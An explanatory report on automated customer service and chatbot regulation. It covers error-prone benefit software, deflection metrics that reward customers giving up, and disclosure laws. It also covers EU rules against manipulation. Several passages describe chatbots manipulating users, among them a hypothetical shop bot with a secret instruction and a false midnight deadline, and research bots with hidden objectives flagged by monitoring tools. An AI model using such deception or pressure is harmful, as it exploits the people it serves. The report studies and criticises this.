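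Michigan later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found 85% of them wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which an employee had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show exactly how much the employees helped. But the 44% error rate shows that involving an employee does not guarantee a sound decision. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

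Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, miscalculated welfare debts by averaging income. It spread people's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while receiving benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the second half, averaging made it look as though they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while on benefits. The government left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and its early letters omitted the phone number of the staff who handled these cases.

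In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement over the government's Robodebt scheme. It found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

A chatbot might have prevented some of these errors by asking people when they had earned the money, if someone had acted on the answers. But it might equally have told everyone who asked about the false debt that they owed it.

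Benefit agencies have since begun to use language models in appeals. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency contracted with Google for a system that reads transcripts of appeal hearings and drafts rulings for a human referee to approve. The system does not talk with the claimant. Michigan's 44% error rate is a reason to ask how much time and information the referee has to check each draft.

### No record to appeal on

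A bank customer in the CFPB's study tried to open a dispute by chat, and an agent said a temporary credit would arrive within 48 hours. The credit never came, and the dispute did not appear in the customer's online account. A second agent confirmed that the first had not opened a dispute and promised to open one, but could not provide a case number. After another 48 hours the dispute still did not appear, and the customer started over with a third agent.

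It is unclear from the complaint whether these agents were software or people. Either way, without a case number or a copy of the chat, the customer could not easily prove when they first raised the dispute, and that date can decide whether they met a legal deadline.

A company can send customers a copy of a written chat at almost no cost, because every message already passes through its computers. A customer without a copy cannot reliably recreate the conversation later, since a language model may answer the same question differently the next day.

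Automated phone lines can be worse, because some do not let callers leave a message. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an anonymous comment on New York City's rulemaking website from a pharmacy customer who had spent more than four minutes yelling at an AI phone system. The customer was trying to leave information that pharmacy staff had asked for to fill a prescription. They would have settled for voicemail instead of a person, which would at least have left the staff a request to answer.

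### How the deflection rate rewards failure

Companies often judge a service chatbot by its deflection rate, the share of contacts that end without a human. Brinsa, who runs a website about chatbot failures, uses the industry's other name for it, containment, and points out that a customer who gives up and closes the chat counts as a success. A second measure, the resolution rate, counts only the problems that the chatbot solved:

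deflection rate = (solved by chatbot + abandoned) / all contacts

resolution rate = solved by chatbot / all contacts

Suppose a hypothetical company receives 1,000 contacts. Its chatbot solves 350 and 250 customers give up, so 600 contacts end without a human. The deflection rate is 60% and the chatbot's resolution rate is 35%. The table adds two hypothetical changes the company could make.

| Invented scenario | Solved by chatbot | Abandoned | Reached a human | Deflection rate | Resolution rate |
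|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 350 | 250 | 400 | 60% | 35% |
| Company hides the route to a human | 350 | 300 | 350 | 65% | 35% |
| Company improves answers for customers who used to give up | 400 | 200 | 400 | 60% | 40% |

The deflection rate is the share of customer inquiries that never reach a human agent. Hiding the route to a human raises this rate by five points without solving any more problems, while helping 50 people who would otherwise have given up doesn't change it. A manager whose bonus depends on deflection therefore has a reason to hide the route and no reason to pay for the extra help, even if nobody at the company wants to mistreat customers.

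When customers give up, a company can also gain more than it saves in staff time. The CFPB cites reports that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction, so the 250 abandoned contacts would save the invented company $175. If 100 of those customers gave up on a $20 refund that the company owed them, it would also keep $2,000. The CFPB suggests that some companies may choose automation partly because it is less likely to waive fees or negotiate, but gives no figures on how many do. Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer protection commissioner, alleged that companies "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and block refunds (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

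Real contacts are harder to classify than invented ones. Someone who leaves a chat silently may have found the answer or lost patience. Repeat contacts can help distinguish the two, since people whose problem remains tend to come back. New York City's proposed rule would require businesses to count contacts from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. That count would still miss people who gave up and never contacted the business again.

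The CFPB doubts that competition reliably punishes bad customer service in banking, because customers discover how hard it is to reach a person only after they have opened an account and something has gone wrong. By then they have spent time on the problem, and moving to another bank would not settle the dispute with the old one.

Public agencies don't make profits, but queues and budgets still give them reasons to automate customer service. In 2025 the U.S. Social Security Administration expanded the use of an AI agent on its national phone line and reported that automation was handling roughly 40% of calls. That figure is closer to a deflection rate, the share of calls kept from reaching staff, than to a resolution rate. It doesn't show how many callers, some of whom depend on the agency for most of their income, got what they needed.

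### What the complaints and surveys show

The CFPB's study is now mainly of historical interest because it documents an older technology. In 2022, all ten of the largest American commercial banks used chatbots, and more than 98 million people dealt with a bank's chatbot. Bank of America's Erica alone had over a billion interactions by that October. Much of the industry still relied on simple rule-based systems, and banks were only starting to test large language models. However, the problems of missing authority and missing records do not depend on how well a chatbot understands English.

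The CFPB did not estimate how often each failure happens. Its cases come from consumer complaints, and customers who checked a balance without trouble had no reason to complain. It did cite one survey in which 80% of consumers who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a human afterwards.

When New York City proposed its rule on October 20, 2026, it cited newer research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Protect Borrowers is also an advocacy group that investigates financial abuses, sues companies and campaigns for new policies, according to its *About Us* page. The city was therefore relying partly on evidence from an organization that favors stricter rules, though this does not discredit the research.

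Consumer surveys consistently find that people dislike automated service, but most come from organizations with an interest in the result. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance Landscape Analysis* (2026) draws on the consumer group's own nationally representative 2025 survey of more than 4,000 Americans. Three quarters had at least some concern that financial companies' AI might be biased or treat people unfairly, and only 8% thought existing law protected them adequately. These answers measure worry about AI in finance generally, and few respondents can have known in detail what the law requires.

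The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of the state's bill on access to human agents, cites two more polls. In one, by the progressive polling group Data for Progress, 70% of Americans called automated phone systems frustrating compared with live support. In the other, by the executive Ori Faran's own company, 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than get an AI assistant immediately, though most of that group would not wait longer than five minutes. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union whose members include customer service workers who stand to lose jobs to chatbots.

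Even a poll funded by Parloa, a company that sells AI service agents, found widespread distrust of chatbots. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,001 American adults polled admitted trying to get around a chatbot, and only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex request. When asked for their worst customer service experience, 25.9% chose a bot that doesn't understand them and 22.8% chose long hold times. But about 85% said they would likely accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa profits if companies conclude that they need better chatbots, so the distrust is more credible than the stated willingness to accept automation.

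A British study came closer than opinion polls can to showing whether people fare worse with a chatbot than with a human at the same company. It sent 190 mystery shoppers to the webchat services of ten financial firms. The Lending Standards Board, the British lending industry's self-regulatory body, published the study, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025). Financial Reporter's *Chatbot services failing to pick up on signs of financial distress* gives figures that appear to come from the same research. Among people who chatted with a human, 74% felt that the firm understood their circumstances, compared with 35% of those who used a chatbot. Half of those who chatted with a human thought the firm addressed signs of vulnerability, such as money trouble, compared with 31% of chatbot users.

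The study measured shoppers' impressions rather than outcomes, and it used a small sample of 190 people across ten firms. It still gives a better comparison than the polls, because people rated a conversation they had just had. Rigid scripts may explain part of the gap, since 74% of the poor experiences were fully templated, while 89% of the excellent ones allowed free-flowing dialogue. Modern language models can converse freely, so the gap may have narrowed since 2025. Human service is an imperfect standard, because half of the people who talked to a human did not think their vulnerability was addressed either.

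### Where automation works well

Automation does save customers time on simple requests. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the cosmetics company's advisers used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code. They now type a prompt, and the company's AI tools have cut the time spent handling a case by 64%. Shoppers at two of its brands can also use the tools to track orders and get answers. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a review by the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, covers studies of customer support, software development and other work that report AI cutting task time by 15% to more than 50%, often with better quality.

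Some of this evidence concerns AI that helps an employee. L'Oréal's software only speeds up a human adviser, who has the authority to issue a discount. The 64% saving therefore shows that a company can use AI to shorten queues without cutting customers off from the people who can help them, but it does not show what would happen if L'Oréal removed the adviser.

Chatbots that work alone are also useful for routine tasks. The CFPB accepts that they can resolve basic inquiries, and the bank chatbots it studied could check a balance or lock a lost card at any hour. In these cases the company and the customer want the same result, and the customer can usually see at once whether it worked. A refund dispute is different because the customer needs someone who can decide against the company. A chatbot without that power doesn't help the customer by refusing the refund faster.

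## Telling people they are talking to a machine

Disclosure was lawmakers' first remedy for chatbots, and it remains the most common. A company can comply by adding a sentence to the chat window without changing the chatbot. Sundaram reports that legislators in 37 American states have introduced more than 120 chatbot bills. The laws that have passed largely require operators to disclose that a chatbot isn't human and to address safety, particularly for children. Stricter proposals have been less successful. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a companion-chatbot law that relies partly on disclosure. He vetoed another bill after amendments had narrowed it. The original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

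Disclosure laws differ mainly in their triggers, meaning the circumstances in which a company has to say anything at all.

### California's 2018 bot law

California passed the first American law of this kind in 2018, and it took effect on July 1, 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). The central provision, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is narrow. A prosecutor has to prove that someone used a bot online intending to mislead a person about its artificial identity, and did so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under the section.

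The double requirement of intent leaves many chatbots outside the law. A shop might name its chatbot Emma because customers like the name, and some of them might think Emma is an employee. If everything the chatbot says about the products is true, the shop isn't trying to deceive customers about the content, so the law probably doesn't apply. The law also doesn't cover a chatbot that only handles complaints, since refusing a refund is not an attempt to make a sale or influence an election.

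The law firm Wiley's *AI Chatbots* (2025) describes the law as applying only to platforms with at least ten million monthly American visitors, though the prohibition itself sets no such minimum. In 2025 the California Legislature considered AB 410, a bill to widen the law, but the bill stalled that August.

### Triggers that ignore intent

Under later laws, the duty to disclose depends on what the user is likely to believe. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context of use. The "provider" under the Act is usually the developer. A bank that rents a finished chatbot therefore depends on its supplier to build the notice in, while a bank that has a chatbot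 built and runs it under its own name is itself the provider. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the notice must come "at the latest at the time of the first interaction".

These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. On July 20, the European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidance on them, leaving formal adoption until every translation was ready. The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding. The law firm William Fry, in *Part 1* of its commentary on the earlier draft, expects national authorities to follow the guidelines closely, but the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide what counts as obvious.

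California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, starts from the opposite default. An operator must give notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that the chatbot is human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. AB 1609, which Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, applies a similar test to customer service at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and also requires them to give customers a way to reach a human agent. The legislature's summary of AB 1609 also uses "would be misled", but the operative text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) uses "is likely to be misled", which should be easier to prove. These businesses may never represent the chatbot as human. The notice must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a voice system has to speak it.

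AB 1609 exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, and exempts credit reporting companies altogether. One of the CFPB's complaints involved a credit reporting company's automated phone line.

The European and Californian defaults lead to different results when a user can't tell whether a chat partner is a person or a program. Article 50 requires a notice because it isn't obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. A Californian company could argue that it doesn't have to give one, because the user hasn't been misled into believing anything. Both tests also depend on public expectations. If people come to assume that every chat window is automated, fewer text chatbots will need a label, while lifelike voices on the telephone may need one more often.

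New York City's proposed rule avoids these questions. A business would commit a deceptive trade practice if its automated system failed to make clear at the start that no human was answering, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. The rule would cover phone menus as well as chatbots, and Sundaram reports that it would apply wherever technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. It would also require businesses to provide timely help and access to a person. The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19, 2026.

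According to *AI Chatbots*, Utah's AI Policy Act generally requires disclosure of AI use only when someone clearly asks, but people in licensed occupations, such as health care or law, must disclose it at the start of a high-risk interaction.

| Rule | When the duty applies | When the notice must come |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 bot law | Someone intends to mislead a person about the bot's identity and the content, to make a sale or influence a vote | No time stated |
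| Utah's AI Policy Act | The user clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | On request, or at the start for professionals |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Always, unless the AI is obvious to a reasonable person | By the first interaction |
| California's SB 243 (companion chatbots) | A reasonable person would believe the chatbot is human, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Repeated for known minors |
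| California's AB 1609 (large businesses) | A reasonable person is likely to believe the chatbot is human | No time stated |
| New York City's proposal | Always, in automated customer service | At the start |

Suppose a very large retailer's chatbot, Emma, refuses a customer a refund without mentioning that it is software. The 2018 law doesn't apply, because nobody is selling anything. SB 243 doesn't apply either, because its definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for customer service. In California the retailer's duty to disclose depends on whether Emma's name and fluent replies would probably fool a reasonable customer, and in Paris it depends on whether a reasonable customer would find it obvious that Emma is a machine. In Utah the retailer has to disclose this only if the customer asks. Only New York City's proposal would settle the matter without a judgment about what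 a reasonable person would think.

### Repeated reminders

One notice at the start may not be enough for someone who talks to a companion chatbot all evening. California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill. In long conversations, operators must also by default remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York State's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, also covers adults. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

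Most conversations end long before the three hours are up. The pressuring farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied worked after five minutes of chat, so a user could meet that tactic every day and never see a second notice. But if reminders came more often, users might start to ignore them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that this happens with repeated security warnings, though changing a warning's appearance slows it down. They also cite brain-imaging evidence that people disregard warnings more when these interrupt a task than when they arrive at a quieter moment, and a reminder on a fixed timer appears regardless of what the user is doing.

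### What changes when people know

Evidence from telephone sales shows that disclosure can change how people respond to a chatbot. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot did not say it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew became curt and ended the call sooner because they thought the machine less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

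That experiment is unusually valuable because it measured real purchases, but it used highly structured calls and predates modern language models. It also doesn't show that disclosure protected anyone from manipulation. The undisclosed chatbot was as competent as a good salesperson, so after disclosure some customers may have rejected a suitable loan because they disliked machines. The most useful finding for lawmakers may be that disclosing late in the conversation reduced the loss of sales. A company therefore has a commercial reason to delay the notice, and neither the 2018 law nor AB 1609 states when it must come.

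Labels do much less to weaken political arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect, even though nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

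The two results are compatible. A customer who hears that a machine is calling can hang up and miss the pitch, whereas survey participants read the message whatever its label. If this explains the difference, a label works mainly by making people leave, and it offers little protection to those who stay because they need a refund or want advice. Knowing that an adviser is a chatbot doesn't stop people from taking its advice. In a trial of 6,474 people, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation.

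Labeling a chatbot as AI may even lower some people's guard. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the recommendations the chatbot steered them toward and less likely to report noticing the steering. The correlations with trust were modest, at 0.22 for compliance and −0.33 for awareness.

Evidence on emotional attachment is thinner. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (Ho, Hancock and Miner, 2018), 98 participants talked about their feelings with a partner described as either a chatbot or a person, and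 benefited about equally either way. Both studies looked at brief exchanges, so they can't show whether a label weakens a bond that has lasted months. People who open a companion app generally already know it is software.

### Warnings about what the chatbot is doing

A more ambitious kind of disclosure would alert users to manipulation as it happens. In 2026 two research teams tested this.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a browser tool in which an animated dog sits beside the chat. A separate language model checks each of the chatbot's replies for dark patterns such as flattery or bias towards a brand. The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to a control group or one of four versions of the tool. Two versions briefed people on dark patterns before the conversation, and two alerted them when a suspicious reply appeared. Within each pair, one version invited reflection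 and the other required a response.

In the control group, people followed the chatbot's steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. The live alert that only invited reflection reduced this to 53.7%, and no other version had a statistically significant effect. When the live alert also required a written response, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Advance training also brought no detectable benefit. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the results give a reason to prefer live alerts but do not rule out the alternatives.

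The second team found a larger effect. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface called DISARM labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant wording, named the tactic and explained which hidden incentive it might serve. Those participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of participants who weren't warned. They also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable.

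The design came from interviews with twelve people who tried a prototype. They used short tags attached to individual messages but mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic the chatbot had used so far, because it held too much to read. One participant had vaguely felt that the chatbot was pushing, and said the tags made the pressure "more apparent". The tags added little when the manipulation was already obvious, so Smith and colleagues made the chatbot's manipulation subtler for the main experiment.

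The two effects are hard to compare because AI Watchdog counted choices and DISARM measured beliefs. Both also tested their warnings on chatbots set up to manipulate. In ordinary use, a tool would mostly monitor honest conversations, where each false alarm could turn someone against good advice. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the danger of indiscriminate distrust, but their experiment could not measure it because every chatbot was manipulative. A shop also has little reason to install software that warns customers about its sales pitch, so a law would have to require the tool or an independent party would have to offer it.

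### Disclosing whom the chatbot serves

The main objection to an AI label is that it doesn't show whose interests the machine serves. Shoppers are wary of a salesperson's praise because they know the salesperson works for the shop. They can't judge an "AI assistant" the same way, because the same model could be working for the customer, the shop or an advertiser.

One answer is to require operators to disclose sponsorship and objectives as well. A travel chatbot might state that it earns a commission on certain hotels and that its operator has told it to favor them. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, sponsorship labels alone helped people identify the promoted titles but did not significantly reduce the share who chose one. DISARM did far better, perhaps because it explained how each message was steering the user, and towards what. But its users saw the tactics, incentives and explanations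 together, so the effect of stating the objective alone is unknown.

Such disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Disclosure can also be incomplete. An operator can disclose an instruction in the system prompt, but it may not know about a tendency the model picked up in training, such as the one that shifted opinions in Frantzi and colleagues' conversations about feminism. A company could also describe its goal in terms that are true but too vague to be useful, such as "helping you find the right product".

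Defenders of disclosure can reply that even a weak notice makes later enforcement easier, because an inspector can open a chat and check for the notice without proving what the company intended or what any customer believed. New York City's proposal has this advantage, but the 2018 law does not, because it makes intent part of the offence. A statement of objectives would give an inspector more to check. If a company declares that nobody pays for its recommendations and its system prompt lists paying brands, the regulator has a false statement in writing, which is much simpler to prosecute than subtle pressure. Notices also help customers, since someone who knows that software refused the refund has a reason to ask for a person and keep a copy of the chat.

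There has been little time to test this reply. By December 2026, Article 50 had applied for four months, AB 1609 was due to take effect in January, and New York City's rule was still a proposal. The reply also assumes that companies won't use a notice as a defence by arguing that the customer had fair warning. The 2018 law protects companies that disclose from liability under that section only. AB 1609 goes further and states that complying with it does not relieve a business of its duties under any other law.

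## General bans on manipulation in European and American law

A chatbot can disclose that it is a machine and still manipulate the user, so some laws ban manipulation itself. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which excludes most sales conversations. Consumer law in Europe and the United States covers smaller harms, but it handles false claims better than emotional pressure. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would expressly ban manipulative interfaces.

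### Article 5 of the AI Act, tested on one sale

Suppose a student asks an electronics shop's chatbot for a cheap laptop, and mentions that a thief took the last one, with a term's coursework on it. The shop has told the chatbot to sell a two-year protection plan for €240 and to keep that instruction secret. The chatbot brings up the theft three times and falsely says that the plan's price will rise at midnight. It doesn't mention that the plan replaces hardware but not lost files. The student buys the plan.

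The ban on manipulative AI systems in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. It covers both selling and using such a system, so it binds developers and deployers. An authority has to establish every element of the ban. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets each element, but they do not bind courts. Under the guidelines, there must also be a plausible causal link between the technique and the changed behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm.

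The first element is a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The student could read everything the chatbot wrote, so nothing was subliminal, but the false deadline was deceptive and dwelling on the theft was arguably manipulative. The guidelines include systems that pick up manipulative tactics in training without anyone wanting them to, even though "purposefully" suggests that intent must be proved. The Act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the technique need not be hidden. The shop's best reply is that the preamble exempts common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, but a lie about the price would not qualify.

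The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The student did not know that the plan left coursework unprotected, which is good evidence of an impaired decision. But someone who has just lost a laptop might have bought the plan anyway. The guidelines take the idea of material distortion from consumer law, which is based on how an average person would probably respond, so the authority may not need to establish what this student was thinking. The shop's sales figures with and without the secret instruction would be even better evidence.

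The claim would probably fail because the harm must be significant. Under the guidelines, that depends on how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A loss of €240 matters to a student, but it may be reversible, because EU law generally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase. An authority could try adding up all customers' losses, because the ban also mentions harm to a "group of persons". If 100,000 customers bought unsuitable plans in the same way, they would lose €24 million in total. The Act does not specify whether many small losses together count as significant harm.

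The result could be different if the same chatbot worked for a lender and talked someone behind on the rent into a high-interest loan, because Article 5(1)(b) might then apply too. It covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, distort the person's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm, whatever technique they use. The guidelines give the example of aiming predatory financial products at people in poor neighbourhoods. Distress over a stolen laptop doesn't fit any of the three categories of vulnerability.

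The guidelines also leave loneliness out of Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can feel lonely, although exploiting it may still breach Article 5(1)(a). This is a serious gap for companion chatbots. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that lawmakers did not design the AI Act with relationships between people and conversational AI in mind. The ban can still apply to a chatbot that endangers someone's health. The guidelines give the example of a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the AI Act and the EU's other recent digital laws "narrow by design", and the harm threshold is a large part of the reason.

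### The lower bar in EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any trader dealing with consumers in the EU, before, during and after a sale, and does not require significant harm. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a statement from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, calls the directive a "safety net" for cases that specialised laws miss.

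The directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. It also has a general clause against conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming, in order to rush the customer, that an offer will last only a very short time. The chatbot's midnight deadline fits that description, so the authority would win on this point without showing that the lie influenced anyone.

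The missing information about files is probably a misleading omission, since an average customer worried about coursework would need it to decide. The shop could not defend itself by pointing out that other customers heard something different. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The EU's Court of Justice held that a single false statement to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did not mean to deceive. The ruling is useful against chatbots because their replies vary between customers. The cable customer had been trying to cancel a contract, so the same reasoning would apply when a complaints chatbot misstates someone's rights.

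The repeated reminders of the theft are harder to challenge. An aggressive practice involves harassment, coercion or undue influence, and undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. A shop has little power over a student who can close the chat window. But the directive does count it against a trader to knowingly exploit a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The transcript would prove that the shop's system had a record of the theft, but a court might not consider a stolen laptop grave enough.

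Whether a practice is unfair depends heavily on how rational the law expects the average consumer to be. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside its loans, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. It declined to treat selling the two products together as always unfair, and still required proof that the practice was likely to distort behaviour materially. An authority can therefore argue that a chatbot exploited a bias, but must also prove that this effect was likely.

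### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the directive with a regulation that keeps its substance and applies directly in every member state. The Commission hopes to end differences between the 27 national versions and to enforce the rules itself in some cases. A new chapter would add rules for digital markets. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations and notes that breaching any of them would be unfair in itself.

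The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable under which the rules would fully bind companies by 2030.

Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes from Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act. That article applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices covered by consumer law or data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a shop that runs its own chatbot. An authority could challenge the repeated reminders of the theft as manipulation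 without proving that the shop held a position of power or that the student suffered significant harm.

A conversation is less obviously an "online interface". The Digital Services Act defines the term as any software, including websites and apps. If the new act follows that definition, the term covers chatbots and the software that answers telephone calls, even though the caller sees no screen. A company could still argue that it designed only the chat window and that the model produced the sentences. The word "operating" weakens that argument, because a chatbot operates by producing sentences. The broad reading also suits the purpose of the ban, since words can steer users in a chat as buttons and colours do on a web page. Early commentary concentrates on websites and apps, so it would help if the legislators mentioned conversations explicitly.

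### The blacklist

Article 10 also refers to a list of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* summarises ten from a draft that leaked two days before the proposal was published. The published version also lists ten, though its wording may differ. The right-hand column gives hypothetical chatbot versions.

| Pattern in the leaked draft | Possible version in a conversation |
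|---|---|
| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up | The chatbot takes orders at once but sends cancellations to a phone line |
| Hiding prices or renewal terms | It mentions the monthly price but not the automatic renewal |
| Wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative | It says only the premium plan will work |
| Making false or unfounded claims about availability or popularity | It says most students buy the plan, without any data |
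| Repeating scarcity warnings during checkout | It says "only two left" before each question |
| Preselecting extra products or quantities | It adds the plan to the order unless the customer objects |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | It replies that careful owners don't take that risk |
| Constantly pressing people to change a choice they have made | It asks "Are you sure?" after every refusal |
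| Using confusing double negatives | It asks whether they would prefer not to decline cover |
| Sending notifications that falsely imply someone has made contact | A companion app announces a message that nobody sent |

The list applies quite well to conversation, but it omits two tactics that stood out in experiments. One is a companion chatbot's hint that there is one more thing to say, which De Freitas and colleagues tested. Such a hint is neither constant pressure nor a claim about a product. The other is underselling the alternatives, as the chatbots did in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. An authority would have to pursue both under the general ban.

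The Commission could add or change patterns by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers given by the legislators. Only the legislators can amend the current directive's list. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change but want the power to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. Constitutionally, a delegated act may not alter essential elements of a law, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, disputes are likely over whether a new outright ban is essential.

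### Time, vulnerability and conflicts of interest

Under the proposal, continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues describe this as writing an existing interpretation of the directive into the law. An authority could then treat a companion app's manipulative goodbye as an unfair practice even if the user buys nothing.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling and, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), "certain AI interactions". It mostly requires that users be able to turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the advocacy group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, as cookie banners do. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because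 it might disrupt business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks legislators to make clear that offering an off switch is no defence for a manipulative design.

The proposal would also change the vulnerability test. The directive protects people who are vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal refers to disability, age, credulity or any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The last category could include bereavement or severe loneliness, which Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act does not cover. It would remain doubtful whether the student's theft qualifies.

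Consumer advocates and companies object to this test for opposite reasons. Domínguez de Olazábal complains that "being vulnerable is no longer enough", since exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure, and companies can infer these from behaviour. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out the view of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, which calls the definition vague. The association fears that services would have to monitor users for addiction or financial distress, in conflict with data protection law. This fear has some basis when a company can learn of a problem only by looking for it, but less when the user has told the chatbot directly, as the student did.

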